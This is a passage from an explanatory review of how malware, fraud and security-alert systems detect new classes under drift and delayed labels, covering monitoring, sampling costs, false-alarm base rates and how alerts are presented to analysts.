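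The expanded version reprints the reviews that an earlier draft received from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. One reviewer found that the released code set the threshold only once, although the text described monthly resets. Herzog and colleagues recalculated the results with monthly resets. The sixteen combinations stayed in much the same order by F1 on accepted apps (a rank correlation of 0.91), but a Transcendent version replaced HCC in first place. Herzog and colleagues also added Transcendent and six more classifiers after reviewers objected that the draft covered only four.

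Another reviewer noted that an app can be useful for retraining even if the classifier already labels it correctly, so a poor ranking of errors doesn't prove that analysts labeled the wrong apps. Testing that would require a comparison with randomly chosen apps, which the study still lacks. One reviewer also argued that the main finding was already known in other areas of machine learning, where accurate classifiers often have unreliable confidence scores. The study's newer contribution is to follow the problem through months of retraining.

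When Herzog and colleagues repeated the main runs, HCC and two other classifiers gave identical results. Six others, including Drebin and DeepDrebin, did not, because the exact version of their training code had been lost. Small differences between classifiers therefore deserve little weight.

Across three older collections of apps, F1 barely changed over time on one, mostly rose on another and declined slightly for most combinations on the third. DeepDrebin and all four Transcendent versions gained from abstention on every older collection at every labeling budget. CADE's scores still usually had the worst excess area. Herzog and colleagues give more weight to Hypercube because its harmless and malicious apps come from a single app market and have reliable publication dates, but the steep decline on Hypercube may be specific to that market and period.

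A warning that looks unnecessary may turn out to be justified if the app's original label was wrong. *McNdroid* (2026), a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, includes apps whose labels changed after the first annotation. In the early years, classifiers tended to be less certain about these apps than about others. In 2016, for example, a classifier using features of the apps' files had an average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.48 for relabeled apps and 0.34 for other apps. The later years contain too few relabeled apps for a reliable comparison.

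Other researchers simulate change by leaving selected malware out of training. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) did this with classifiers that use maps of which functions in an app call one another. Performance fell by up to 45 percent on unfamiliar variants. They also wanted to test change over time, but had too few suitable apps. Researchers who hold out malware know what is new, whereas the Hypercube results combine new families, changes in old ones and changes in harmless apps.

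Neither study includes an opponent who responds to the classifier being tested. Some malware writers in the Hypercube data were presumably trying to evade real security products, so some of the drift is probably deliberate, but they had no reason to target CADE's distance score or Transcendent's credibility threshold. An opponent who could observe those scores might make the warnings become unreliable faster.

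## How do fraud systems notice a new kind of fraud?

A bank can't take apart a suspicious payment the way an analyst can take apart a program, and the complaint that reveals a fraud may not arrive for weeks or even years.

### One payment, three outcomes

Suppose on March 2 a thief uses a stolen card number to buy headphones online for £132. Within a fraction of a second, the bank's classifier computes a fraud score from details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the card's recent use. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the bank approves payments with low scores, refuses those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst.

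If the bank approves the payment, the customer may notice it on a statement on March 28 and dispute it. The bank investigates, reverses the payment (a chargeback) and has a confirmed label by the middle of April. Disputes and investigations typically take 30 to 180 days to produce a label, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Until the customer disputes the payment, the bank's records contain no sign of fraud. If the customer still hasn't disputed it by April 1, and the bank retrains its classifier that day and counts every undisputed payment as legitimate, the classifier will be trained to treat the theft as a legitimate payment.

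If an analyst phones the customer instead, the bank may learn the same day whether the payment was fraudulent. But investigators can contact only a few cardholders a day, those with the riskiest payments, according to *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), a peer-reviewed study of real card data.

If a bank refuses a payment, the customer has no charge to dispute, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. An honest customer might complain, or might just use another card. This is a form of censored feedback. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a simulation of a fraud system in which each new model trains on all refused payments as frauds. This training can reinforce mistakes. If a bank wrongly refuses payments to a new ticket shop, the next model learns that payments to this shop are fraudulent and refuses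 more of them.

### When the customer approves the payment

In authorized push payment fraud, as defined in the *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, a fraudster posing as a genuine payee tricks someone into sending money. The customer uses their own phone and passes the usual security checks. If the bank calls to ask about the payment, the customer may say it is genuine, because they believe it is.

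Investment scams often start with small payments that "may not appear unusual", according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. Suppose a customer sends £100 to a fake trading company in January, £1,000 in February and £10,000 in March. By March the company is a familiar payee, and it looks trustworthy because nobody has disputed the two earlier payments. Some victims take years to realize they have lost their money.

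British losses from these customer-approved scams rose 19 percent to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from payments customers had not authorized fell 5 percent to £703.4 million. UK Finance divides the approved scams into two groups. In the first, a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a home buyer false account details for their lawyer. Banks can catch some of these by checking that the payee's name matches the account. This group's share of approved-scam losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In the second group, the money reaches the payee the victim intended, but the payee is a fraudster. Losses in this group rose 35 percent in a year to £437 million, including a record £221.5 million from investment scams.

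We would expect this if criminals were moving to schemes that name checks can't catch, but the figures alone don't prove that they are. The figures also lag, because UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and some of the 2025 cases began much earlier.

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to include losses from scams involving AI. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses from these scams, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers used AI to make cloned voices, identity documents, social media profiles and videos of public figures or relatives. Older adults lost $352 million of that $893 million, according to the seniors' organization AARP.

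According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said its count of AI-assisted fraud might be too low. A victim may never learn that software generated the voice on the phone. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, the FBI could confirm AI use in cases worth $632 million, or about 7 percent.

A cloned voice changes how a scammer persuades the victim, but the payment may look the same as in an older scam. So a scheme can be new to the FBI without anything new appearing in a bank's payment data. Generated documents and faces are more useful for opening accounts. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes and synthetic identities to get past identity checks, but they don't say how often.

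### Searching for a scheme without labels

A classifier works best on fraud that resembles past cases. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested several systems on 16,140 transactions over nine weeks from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack with low-value transactions accounted for 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds. CatBoost, a widely used classifier that combines many decision trees, missed much of the attack. Periodic retraining raised its detection rate on the attack by only 9.2 percentage points, because even the latest version predated the new pattern.

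A novelty score doesn't require examples of the new scheme. Similarly, in the Coinbase test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw no labeled examples of the attack but compared each transaction with the customer's recent ones. It detected 38.4 percentage points more of the attack than CatBoost did. The model needed this history to outperform CatBoost. Over all nine weeks, its detection rate was 5.0 points above CatBoost's with the history and 21.6 points below it without.

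Coinbase's disclosure rules allowed Tan and colleagues to publish only differences from CatBoost, so the actual detection rates are unknown. The method also needs a customer's earlier transactions for comparison, and 36 percent of the transactions had none. On a separate set of 55 high-value frauds, the language model's detection rate was 16.4 percentage points below CatBoost's. Adding rules based on confirmed errors raised it to 10.9 points above CatBoost's, but those rules required labels. The model took an average of 1.4 seconds per transaction, and CatBoost took less than 0.1, so the team proposes using the model only for difficult cases.

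Much simpler novelty scores can also work well on card payments. *FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) used an isolation forest with five features on data from an unnamed financial institution, where about 0.2 percent of payments were known frauds. Of the 100 payments it ranked highest, about 86 were known frauds, compared with 71 for XGBoost, a classifier with over 400 features. XGBoost did better in the top 1,000, finding 712 known frauds to the isolation forest's 479. The isolation forest wasn't entirely independent of labels, because the researchers had used known frauds to choose features. A novelty score would also miss a scheme whose payments stay within the customer's normal habits, as in the early stages of an investment scam.

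Clustering can reveal a scheme that is hard to see in any single payment. For each card, Cordeiro and colleagues counted the payments, the distinct amounts and the distinct time gaps between payments, and calculated the median amount. A card with 100 payments exactly five seconds apart has only one distinct time gap, which suggests automation. Analysts then looked at plots of these features and marked groups of unusual cards.

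Clustering found three behaviors that the institution's experts hadn't known about. One card in the first group was used for 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart, and most went to the same small merchant. The institution had considered these payments legitimate but later confirmed they were fraudulent. A card in the second group was used for 65 small, round payments about 15 seconds apart, which the experts judged highly suspicious. In the third group, a card was used for 16 payments of varying amounts about a second apart, and the experts couldn't tell whether they were fraudulent. Clustering can therefore find a new behavior without revealing whether it is fraud. It would also miss a scheme that lacks the repetition these features measure, or one with too few cases to form a group.

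Banks can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared device, merchant or recipient. The 65 round payments all went to one merchant, which had only one other transaction that day. The victims of an investment scam may have nothing else in common, but their money may pass through the same accounts. Criminals often move stolen money through the accounts of other people, known as money mules, and UK Finance counted 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. An opponent can weaken this evidence by using separate accounts and devices for each fraud, but this costs more. A bank that sees only its own customers may also miss links between victims at different banks.

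*Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) notes that card fraud usually comes in a series of payments, often small at first. A system that looks for a pattern across the whole series can do better than one that evaluates each payment separately. However, it may need several payments to detect the pattern, and the thief keeps whatever the bank has already let through.

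### Monitoring while the labels are missing

Banks can watch for signs that a classifier is failing before the true labels arrive. For example, they can check whether the payments have changed, whether the fraud scores have shifted or whether the classifier has become less certain. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested these three kinds of monitor on a public collection of 590,540 online payments, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days and monitored five later 30-day windows.

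When Solozobov added random noise to three features, including the payment amount, the combined monitoring score reacted in all five windows. In another test, Solozobov left the features unchanged but relabeled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate. The recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6 percent in the first monitored window to 0.2 percent in the last, and the classifier's F1 fell from 0.16 to 0.01. The monitors' readings in all five windows were identical to those without relabeling, so they raised no alarm about the change.

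This outcome was certain in advance because the monitors use only the features and the classifier's output, and neither had changed. In Solozobov's test with 1.37 million loans, relabeling also left all four monitors' readings unchanged. Turning frauds into legitimate payments is also the reverse of a new scheme, in which payments that look legitimate are fraudulent.

The success with noisy features is also less impressive than it sounds. Solozobov counted a detection when the score differed from the score for an undisturbed copy of the same window, and a bank wouldn't have that copy. The change was also huge, pushing the measure of feature drift to more than 50 times its usual alarm threshold.

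No method that uses only features could have done better, just as no novelty score can flag malware that matches harmless apps in every measured feature. If a bank approves 1,000 transfers to new payees, the amounts, times and devices may be the same whether all of the transfers are legitimate or 200 are scams. Deng proves a more general version, in which the observed data are the same whether none or all of the automatically approved payments are fraudulent. Older labels don't solve the problem unless the bank assumes something about how the risk has changed since those labels were collected.

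A new scheme usually leaves some trace. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, points out that a new class changes the overall mix of inputs even before anyone labels it. But the change may be too small to notice. If a bank normally handles about 10,000 similar transfers a week, chance alone typically changes that number by about 100. A scheme that adds 500 transfers would stand out, but one that adds 50 would not.

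A monitor that keeps adapting could learn to treat a new fraud scheme as normal. Komorniczak's detector therefore uses two autoencoders. One retrains whenever the data shift, while the other can learn a new class only after someone has confirmed it. In fraud detection, that confirmation might take months. The tests used only artificial data.

### Paying to learn the truth

A card issuer can get labels for refused payments by approving a small random share of them and seeing which ones customers dispute. Suppose it refuses 100,000 online purchases a month and approves another 1,000, chosen at random, that it would otherwise have refused. If 300 of those 1,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the experiment costs about £39,600, based on UK Finance's average loss of £132 per case for this type of fraud. This estimate is rough because a case can include several payments.

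In return, the issuer learns that about 30 percent of the purchases it refuses are fraudulent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. It can then estimate that it refuses roughly 70,000 honest purchases a month. It also gets 1,000 labeled examples that its own decisions haven't distorted, although it still has to wait weeks or months for disputes to arrive.

Whether the sample includes a new scheme depends on how common the scheme is among the refused payments:

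| Scheme's share of refused payments | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

A single example may also look like an isolated theft, so the issuer would probably need several to recognize a scheme.

The same experiment would be much harder to justify for scams in which customers approve the payment. British losses to these scams averaged about £2,320 per case in 2025, so 300 frauds would cost nearly £700,000. The bank would knowingly let some customers send money to criminals, and reimbursement wouldn't undo all the harm. The bank might also learn little from the experiment, since some victims take years to report a scam.

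To find a scheme that the classifier already accepts, the bank has to investigate a random sample of approved payments, for example by calling customers. A random sample of refused payments won't include that scheme. In the simplest case, if 299 randomly chosen approved payments all prove legitimate, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the fraud rate among approved payments was below 1 percent when those payments took place.

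The rate may have risen since then, so Deng has the bank set a limit in advance on how fast it might rise. If it might rise by 0.1 percentage points a week and the checked payments are five weeks old on average, the bank has to show that the earlier rate was below 0.5 percent. That takes 598 legitimate payments in a row instead of 299. Deng's full method needs even more evidence because it tests many thresholds and dates. The assumed limit is the weak point, since an opponent may start a new scheme at any time and expand it quickly.

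In simulations with three public collections of financial data, Deng's method automated 84, 67 and 81 percent of decisions when the risk didn't grow. Analysts still had to review 24, 46 and 43 percent of all cases, which implies they checked roughly 10, 20 and 30 percent of the automated decisions. Few banks could check so many payments by hand. Checking fewer automated decisions would reduce this work, but the bank would have to wait longer for enough evidence to automate anything.

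A compromise is to investigate suspicious cases most often while giving every case some chance of selection. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied this for insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. An insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted fraud risk may never discover that its predictions are wrong for other claims. In their simulations, an insurer using this strategy could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, but one that chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk appeared to learn it correctly. The simulated pattern stayed the same over time, so the study doesn't show how quickly the method would find a new scheme.

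Investigating less suspicious cases means catching fewer frauds in the short term. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* concludes that choosing every case at random is impractical for a real fraud system, because the system would then detect fraud no better than chance.

Reports from customers and other banks cost less and can reveal a scheme that no classifier has flagged. If a scheme has one victim at each of ten banks, the banks may see the pattern when they combine their complaints. UK Finance members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, which the organization associates with savings of £4.9 million. Those savings are small compared with total fraud losses of £1.28 billion, though the figure may not capture every benefit.

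Sharing information outside the banking industry can help catch scams before the victim pays. In Britain, about two-thirds of scams in which the customer approves the payment begin online. UK Finance and a major platform tested whether shared intelligence could improve ad screening, and the platform's detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30 percent.

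## How should the system tell people that something is new?

A novelty detector can do well by the usual measures even when almost all its alerts are false. Suppose a company's computers produce a million events a day, ten of them from a new class. A detector with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate will flag nine or ten of those ten, along with about 10,000 ordinary events, so only about one alert in 1,050 is real.

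If π is the share of events from new classes, D the detection rate and A the false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)A)

For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 9.5 a day, or one for every 105,000 ordinary events (about 0.001 percent). Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only half a real alert a day.

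Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, affecting ten records each. Even if the detector catches all 20 records, it must raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70 percent of the break-in records, the share of real alarms falls only to 58 percent.

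People can learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, even when there are few enough to investigate. A security officer could perhaps look into 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore them all if only two were real.

One remedy is to run the detector on fewer events. If another tool first discards 99 percent of the ordinary events and keeps all ten new ones, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms a day, and roughly one alert in twelve is real. This assumes that the first tool keeps the new class, though an opponent would try to make the tool discard it. It also assumes that the remaining ordinary events are no stranger than the discarded ones, which is probably optimistic.

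### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms and had to rely on research from power stations and factories. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later ran one with 52 volunteers at a university and analyzed the results for 51. Each person saw 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst. For one group, 50 percent of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86 percent were. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

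| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80 to 33 percent is again due to the base rate rather than to worse judgment. The first group passed on roughly 21 percent of its false alarms. Even if the second group had judged as well, only about 40 percent of the alarms it passed on would have been real, because it saw seven real alarms and 43 false ones. The share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups.

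The extra time is better evidence of a burden on the analysts themselves. People in the second group took about 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the first. At 21 seconds each, a first look at 10,000 alarms would take nearly 60 hours.

The experiment found no significant difference in how many real alarms people caught, but this is weak reassurance. Each person had only seven real alarms, so one miss changes that person's rate by 14 percentage points, and the average did fall from 78 to 69 percent. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier study in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99 percent of the messages were harmless, and in the opening example 99.9 percent of the alerts are false.

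Organizations also reduce the load by adding exclusions, rules that silence alerts about activity they have judged harmless. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each one may be reasonable when someone adds it, but together they silence a growing set of events, and a new class that resembles those events will go unnoticed.

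### What a useful alert contains

Since a bare "unknown" doesn't tell an analyst what to do, the alert should give the reason for abstaining:

| Reason for abstaining | What the measurements show | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike anything known | Far from every known class | Study the input and consider creating a new class |
| Ambiguous | Close to two known classes | Look for a measurement that separates those two |
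| Poor data | Missing, damaged or very noisy values | Measure again |

The tests on noisy radio signals showed that a novelty score alone can't always separate the first case from the third. The system therefore needs a separate measure of data quality, such as signal strength or the number of missing values. If more than one reason applies, the alert should list them all.

For the cryptocurrency miner from the earlier sections, an alert might read:

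> An unfamiliar program was found on three office computers. The data is complete. The nearest known family is ransomware, but this program encrypts no files and keeps the processor busy all day. Eleven similar programs have appeared since Monday. Of the last 100 alerts like this, 6 were for new families. The program is quarantined until an analyst decides.

The nearest known family gives the analyst a starting point, and the differences show why the label may not fit. CADE already produces a list of differing features, though an analyst may need help turning 40 or so features into a sentence like this one. The count of similar programs helps distinguish an isolated oddity from the start of a campaign. The record of past alerts gives the base rate, which people tend to neglect when they see only a high novelty score. The analyst can judge the urgency of the decision from the last sentence,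 since a quarantined program can wait longer than a running one.

The analyst's reply needs similar detail. Suppose the program turns out to be a legitimate scientific tool that nobody in the company had used before. The detector correctly flagged it as new, but the analyst found no threat. If the only way to close the alert is to mark it as a false alarm, the records will understate the detector's accuracy, and retraining the detector on them may make it ignore new things.

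### Should the alert include the classifier's guess?

If the system names the nearest known family, the analyst may mistake it for an answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people whether 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A classifier had abstained on all of them. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the classifier had deferred the decision, 20 with the classifier's guess and 20 with both.

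People were most accurate, at 61.9 percent, when they were told that the classifier had deferred but weren't shown its guess, compared with 58.4 percent with no message. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the guess lowered average accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent.

Showing the classifier's guess did harm because people relied on it most when it was wrong. Compared with no message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. At those rates, showing the guess helps on average only if it is right more than 63 percent of the time. The test photographs were chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them, and it was right on 58 percent of all the photographs it deferred.

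For an input from a new class, every known label is wrong, so a guess can only mislead someone who has to name the class. This is a good reason to present the nearest class as a comparison, with the differences listed, rather than as a probable answer. The experiment doesn't show whether analysts would treat it that way, because it tested guesses without a list of differences. The participants were also mostly amateurs. Two experts who took the same test did better when they knew that the classifier had deferred, but the rest of their results followed a different pattern. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

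The best choice may vary from case to case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, let r₀(x) be the chance that a person misjudges case x without some extra information, such as a machine's prediction, and r₁(x) the chance with it. The value of showing the information is then

V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Suppose that people misjudge 30 percent of one kind of email on their own and 20 percent when they see the prediction. The value of showing it is 0.10, so the prediction helps. If the error rates for another kind are 10 and 15 percent, the value is −0.05, and the system should withhold the prediction even if showing it has no other drawback. Giacchetta and colleagues proved that if the system can show the prediction in only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest positive values.

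In two user studies, a policy learned from earlier decisions did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the information. The advantage varied between tasks, perhaps because people were less inclined to follow a prediction they hadn't asked for. The method is also hard to apply to new classes, because estimating V(x) requires past decisions on similar cases, made both with and without the information, and a new class has none.

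### How people react to a system that abstains

Abstaining can change how people treat the system's later answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people each made eight decisions about personal finance. One group received a recommendation from an AI adviser every time. The other group was told that the adviser would give advice only when this seemed useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people in each group switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions.

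Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, a decline that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it partly to confident people putting less mental effort into arguing with an adviser that gives advice less often.

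Security analysts probably resemble the confident group, so this result is mildly encouraging for systems that rarely interrupt them. But the two advisers differed in more than whether they abstained. When one was silent, the other recommended an alternative that was no better than the best answer a participant might already have chosen. That unhelpful advice may have led some of the confident people to stop listening. The abstentions were also random and all the advice was sound, so the experiment measures people's willingness to follow advice rather than their ability to tell good advice from bad.

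The mix of cases that a system sends to people matters too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods of deciding which cases to defer to people. On chest X-rays, where only about 3 percent of the training examples showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred about 10 percent of all cases but between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed-lung cases. Reviewers therefore see a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the system receives.

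Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. People who got a very lopsided set were less accurate on whichever type was more common in it. The researchers suggest that this is like when students doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen "B" five times in a row. People expecting a balanced set may have started to see the rarer type where it wasn't.

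An analyst who sees almost only harmless cases might start escalating some of them. One of Layman and Roden's participants described doing this "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". The opposite mistake is also well documented. According to Pesenti and colleagues, people screening airport bags or mammograms miss more targets when targets are rare. Telling analysts what share of past alerts were real might correct false expectations about the queue, but it wouldn't necessarily make a rare target easier to notice.

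Another proposal is to connect the displayed confidence to the cost of a mistake. With c_A and c_M again as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, an analyst should investigate whenever the probability of an attack is at least

t = c_A / (c_A + c_M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t for investigating an alert is 1/11, or about 9 percent. An analyst who sees only "12 percent likely to be an attack" may dismiss the alert, even though investigating it is the better choice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) therefore proposes a display that combines a corrected probability, a rough indication of its uncertainty and a recommendation based on t.

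Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation found far lower losses with this display than with a misleading one, but no people took part. The simulation used a fixed rule for each analyst: one misled by raw confidence scores investigated only above 70 percent, and one using the new display investigated above 9 percent. Because misses counted so heavily toward the losses, the second rule was almost bound to win. The uncertainty warning also made no difference to the decisions, because it applied to probabilities between 45 and 55 percent, which the second rule would investigate anyway. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a follow-up study with people, and its results would be more informative.

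Even the experiments with people provide little evidence about professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers. About a third simulated the AI system instead of building one.

### Explaining how a family has changed

When a known malware family changes, an analyst may learn more from a short description of the change than from a novelty score. In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) train a program to describe a family with if–then rules, then train it again on newer members and compare the two descriptions. For example, the old rule might be "imports encryption functions and has no valid signature", and the new one "imports encryption functions and has more than eight sections". The analyst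 can see which condition has disappeared and which has replaced it.

The method measures the size of a change by applying both sets of rules to the same programs. If they disagree on 12 of 100 programs, the distance is 0.12. In tests on six families, with different numbers of features, the method gave the right answer in 442 of 480 trials, or 92 percent. It made no mistakes on two of the families but was wrong 22.5 percent of the time on the DCRat family.

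A software tool generated all the changes, and the researchers kept only altered programs that evaded a particular classifier. They set the threshold halfway between the typical distance within the original family and the typical distance to the altered version. A defender waiting for an unknown change wouldn't know the distance to the altered version. The method also needs to know which family a program belongs to, so it explains changes in known classes but doesn't detect new classes.

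Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested a similar idea on real malware collected over time. They trained a decision tree for each two-month period and compared how much the trees' rules relied on each feature. When the trees had to tell two malware families apart, the best comparison method had an average correlation of 0.42 with later changes in accuracy, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. The share of programs rejected by a version of Transcendent had an average correlation of 0.23. Each correlation rests on only a few periods, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. In a separate test, which used two-week periods and had the trees tell malware from harmless programs, the best average was only 0.11. This suggests that such descriptions are better suited to periodic reports than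 to urgent alerts.

Neither team tested its rules on analysts. Even a readable rule can be hard to understand. Some of the ten features that Kalný and colleagues used have names like "lib_hash_3", which stands for a numerical grouping of imported libraries rather than a particular library. An analyst who learns that this feature has become more important still doesn't know what the malware does differently.

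### Sending doubtful cases to the right place

A system can also reduce the burden by sorting cases before anyone sees them. Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, describes a malware system with four outcomes: accept the classifier's label, send the case for review, escalate it as high-risk, or flag it as possibly new. It works in stages:

1. Several models classify the program, and the system measures how confident they are and how much they disagree.
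2. It accepts the label only if every measure passes. For example, confidence must be at least 90 percent.
3. It escalates cases with especially weak evidence, such as confidence below 60 percent.
4. It compares the pattern of these measures with the typical pattern for each known family, and flags unusual ones as possibly new.

Across 152,000 test samples from three collections, the system accepted 93.1 percent of the labels, and 99.86 percent of those were right. Roughly 190 of the 141,500 accepted labels were wrong, and about 10,500 cases were left for people to review. Results varied widely between collections. On the hardest one, the system sent 40 percent of the samples for review, and 2.8 percent of the labels it accepted were wrong.

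The novelty stage is the least convincing part. It uses the models' certainty, not the program's own features, so it may miss a new family that the models label confidently. It was also hard to calibrate. A threshold meant to flag about the strangest 5 percent of samples did roughly that on two collections but flagged all 8,790 test samples from the third. Nti attributes this to an overly strict threshold and adjusted it. One possible cause is that the models were almost perfectly confident on that collection, which would have left nearly all the scores tied.

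"Escalate" was also only a label in this study, and no stronger model or senior analyst reviewed the cases that received it. Nti estimated the burden on analysts from the number of reviews and didn't test the system with users. We therefore still don't know whether people would make better decisions with four categories than with a single queue.

### Choices under time pressure

An alert should interrupt someone if acting immediately is expected to prevent more harm than the interruption causes. Suppose an interruption takes an hour of an analyst's time, and leaving a new malware family until the next day would add 50 hours of cleanup. If one alert in 20 is real, responding immediately saves 2.5 hours on average, which justifies the interruption. If one in 1,050 is real, it saves about three minutes, so the alert should wait in a queue. An unfamiliar radar that may be guiding a missile justifies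 an interruption at a much lower probability, because the crew can't wait until tomorrow to decide.

Grouping similar events can change this calculation. Suppose the 10,000 daily false alarms in the opening example fall into 200 groups, and the new events form a group of their own. An analyst then has 201 groups to check, one of them real, instead of about 10,010 events. The gain depends on how well the groups match real categories. If the system groups the new events with similar-looking ordinary ones, an analyst who checks one example may dismiss the whole group. An opponent can make this more likely by making members of a new class differ from one another or resemble common false alarms.

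Waiting for a group to form also delays the alert. If the system alerts people only after flagging ten similar events, and it flags 9.5 a day, the alert will usually come on the second day. For dangerous classes, it may be better to create an alert for the first event and add later ones to it, raising its priority as the group grows. Analysts then get a single updated alert instead of ten separate ones.

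While the alert waits, the system has to do something with the input:

| Setting | Cautious default | Cost if the input is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Quarantine the program | Someone can't use legitimate software |
| Fraud | Hold the payment | An honest customer has to wait |
| Electronic warfare | Treat the source as dangerous | The crew may change course or abandon its task |

A cautious default is hard to justify when nearly all alerts are false. In the opening example, it would block 10,000 ordinary events a day to stop nine or ten new ones. A system could instead keep a closer record of mildly unusual events and block only the most suspicious. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every alert is costly and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. Waiting lets more evidence accumulate, but it is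 a poor choice if the first event can do most of the damage.

The default also needs a rule for when nobody responds in time. If the system releases unreviewed inputs after a day, an opponent who floods the queue can get a new class through without deceiving anyone. If it blocks them indefinitely, the same flood can disrupt ordinary work. It helps to weigh these two risks separately, so a company might release unfamiliar programs on a test computer after a day but never on the computers that run its payroll.

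### What a response reveals

Any visible response gives the opponent information. If a bank refuses a payment within a second, the thief learns that something about that payment was suspicious. If a military aircraft starts jamming a new radar signal, the radar's operators learn that the aircraft detected it. Over many attempts, an opponent can use such responses to find out what the detector accepts.

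Delaying responses reduces the number of times the opponent can adjust. An opponent who gets a response every minute could adjust up to 1,440 times a day, compared with once if the defender responds daily. The opponent can still send many inputs at once and compare the results, but has to choose them all before seeing any response. Delay also gives the defender time to find related accounts or programs before the opponent abandons them.

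Delaying a response lets the harm continue. Suppose a new fraud scheme steals £132 from each of 50 customers a day. Waiting one day to respond costs £6,600. If responding immediately would lead the thieves to switch to a version that steals at the same rate but goes undetected for three days, it would cost £19,800. Waiting would then be cheaper, provided the delayed response stops them for good. If the thieves will switch whenever the bank responds, waiting only adds a day of losses. The bank would rarely know in advance which of these is true.

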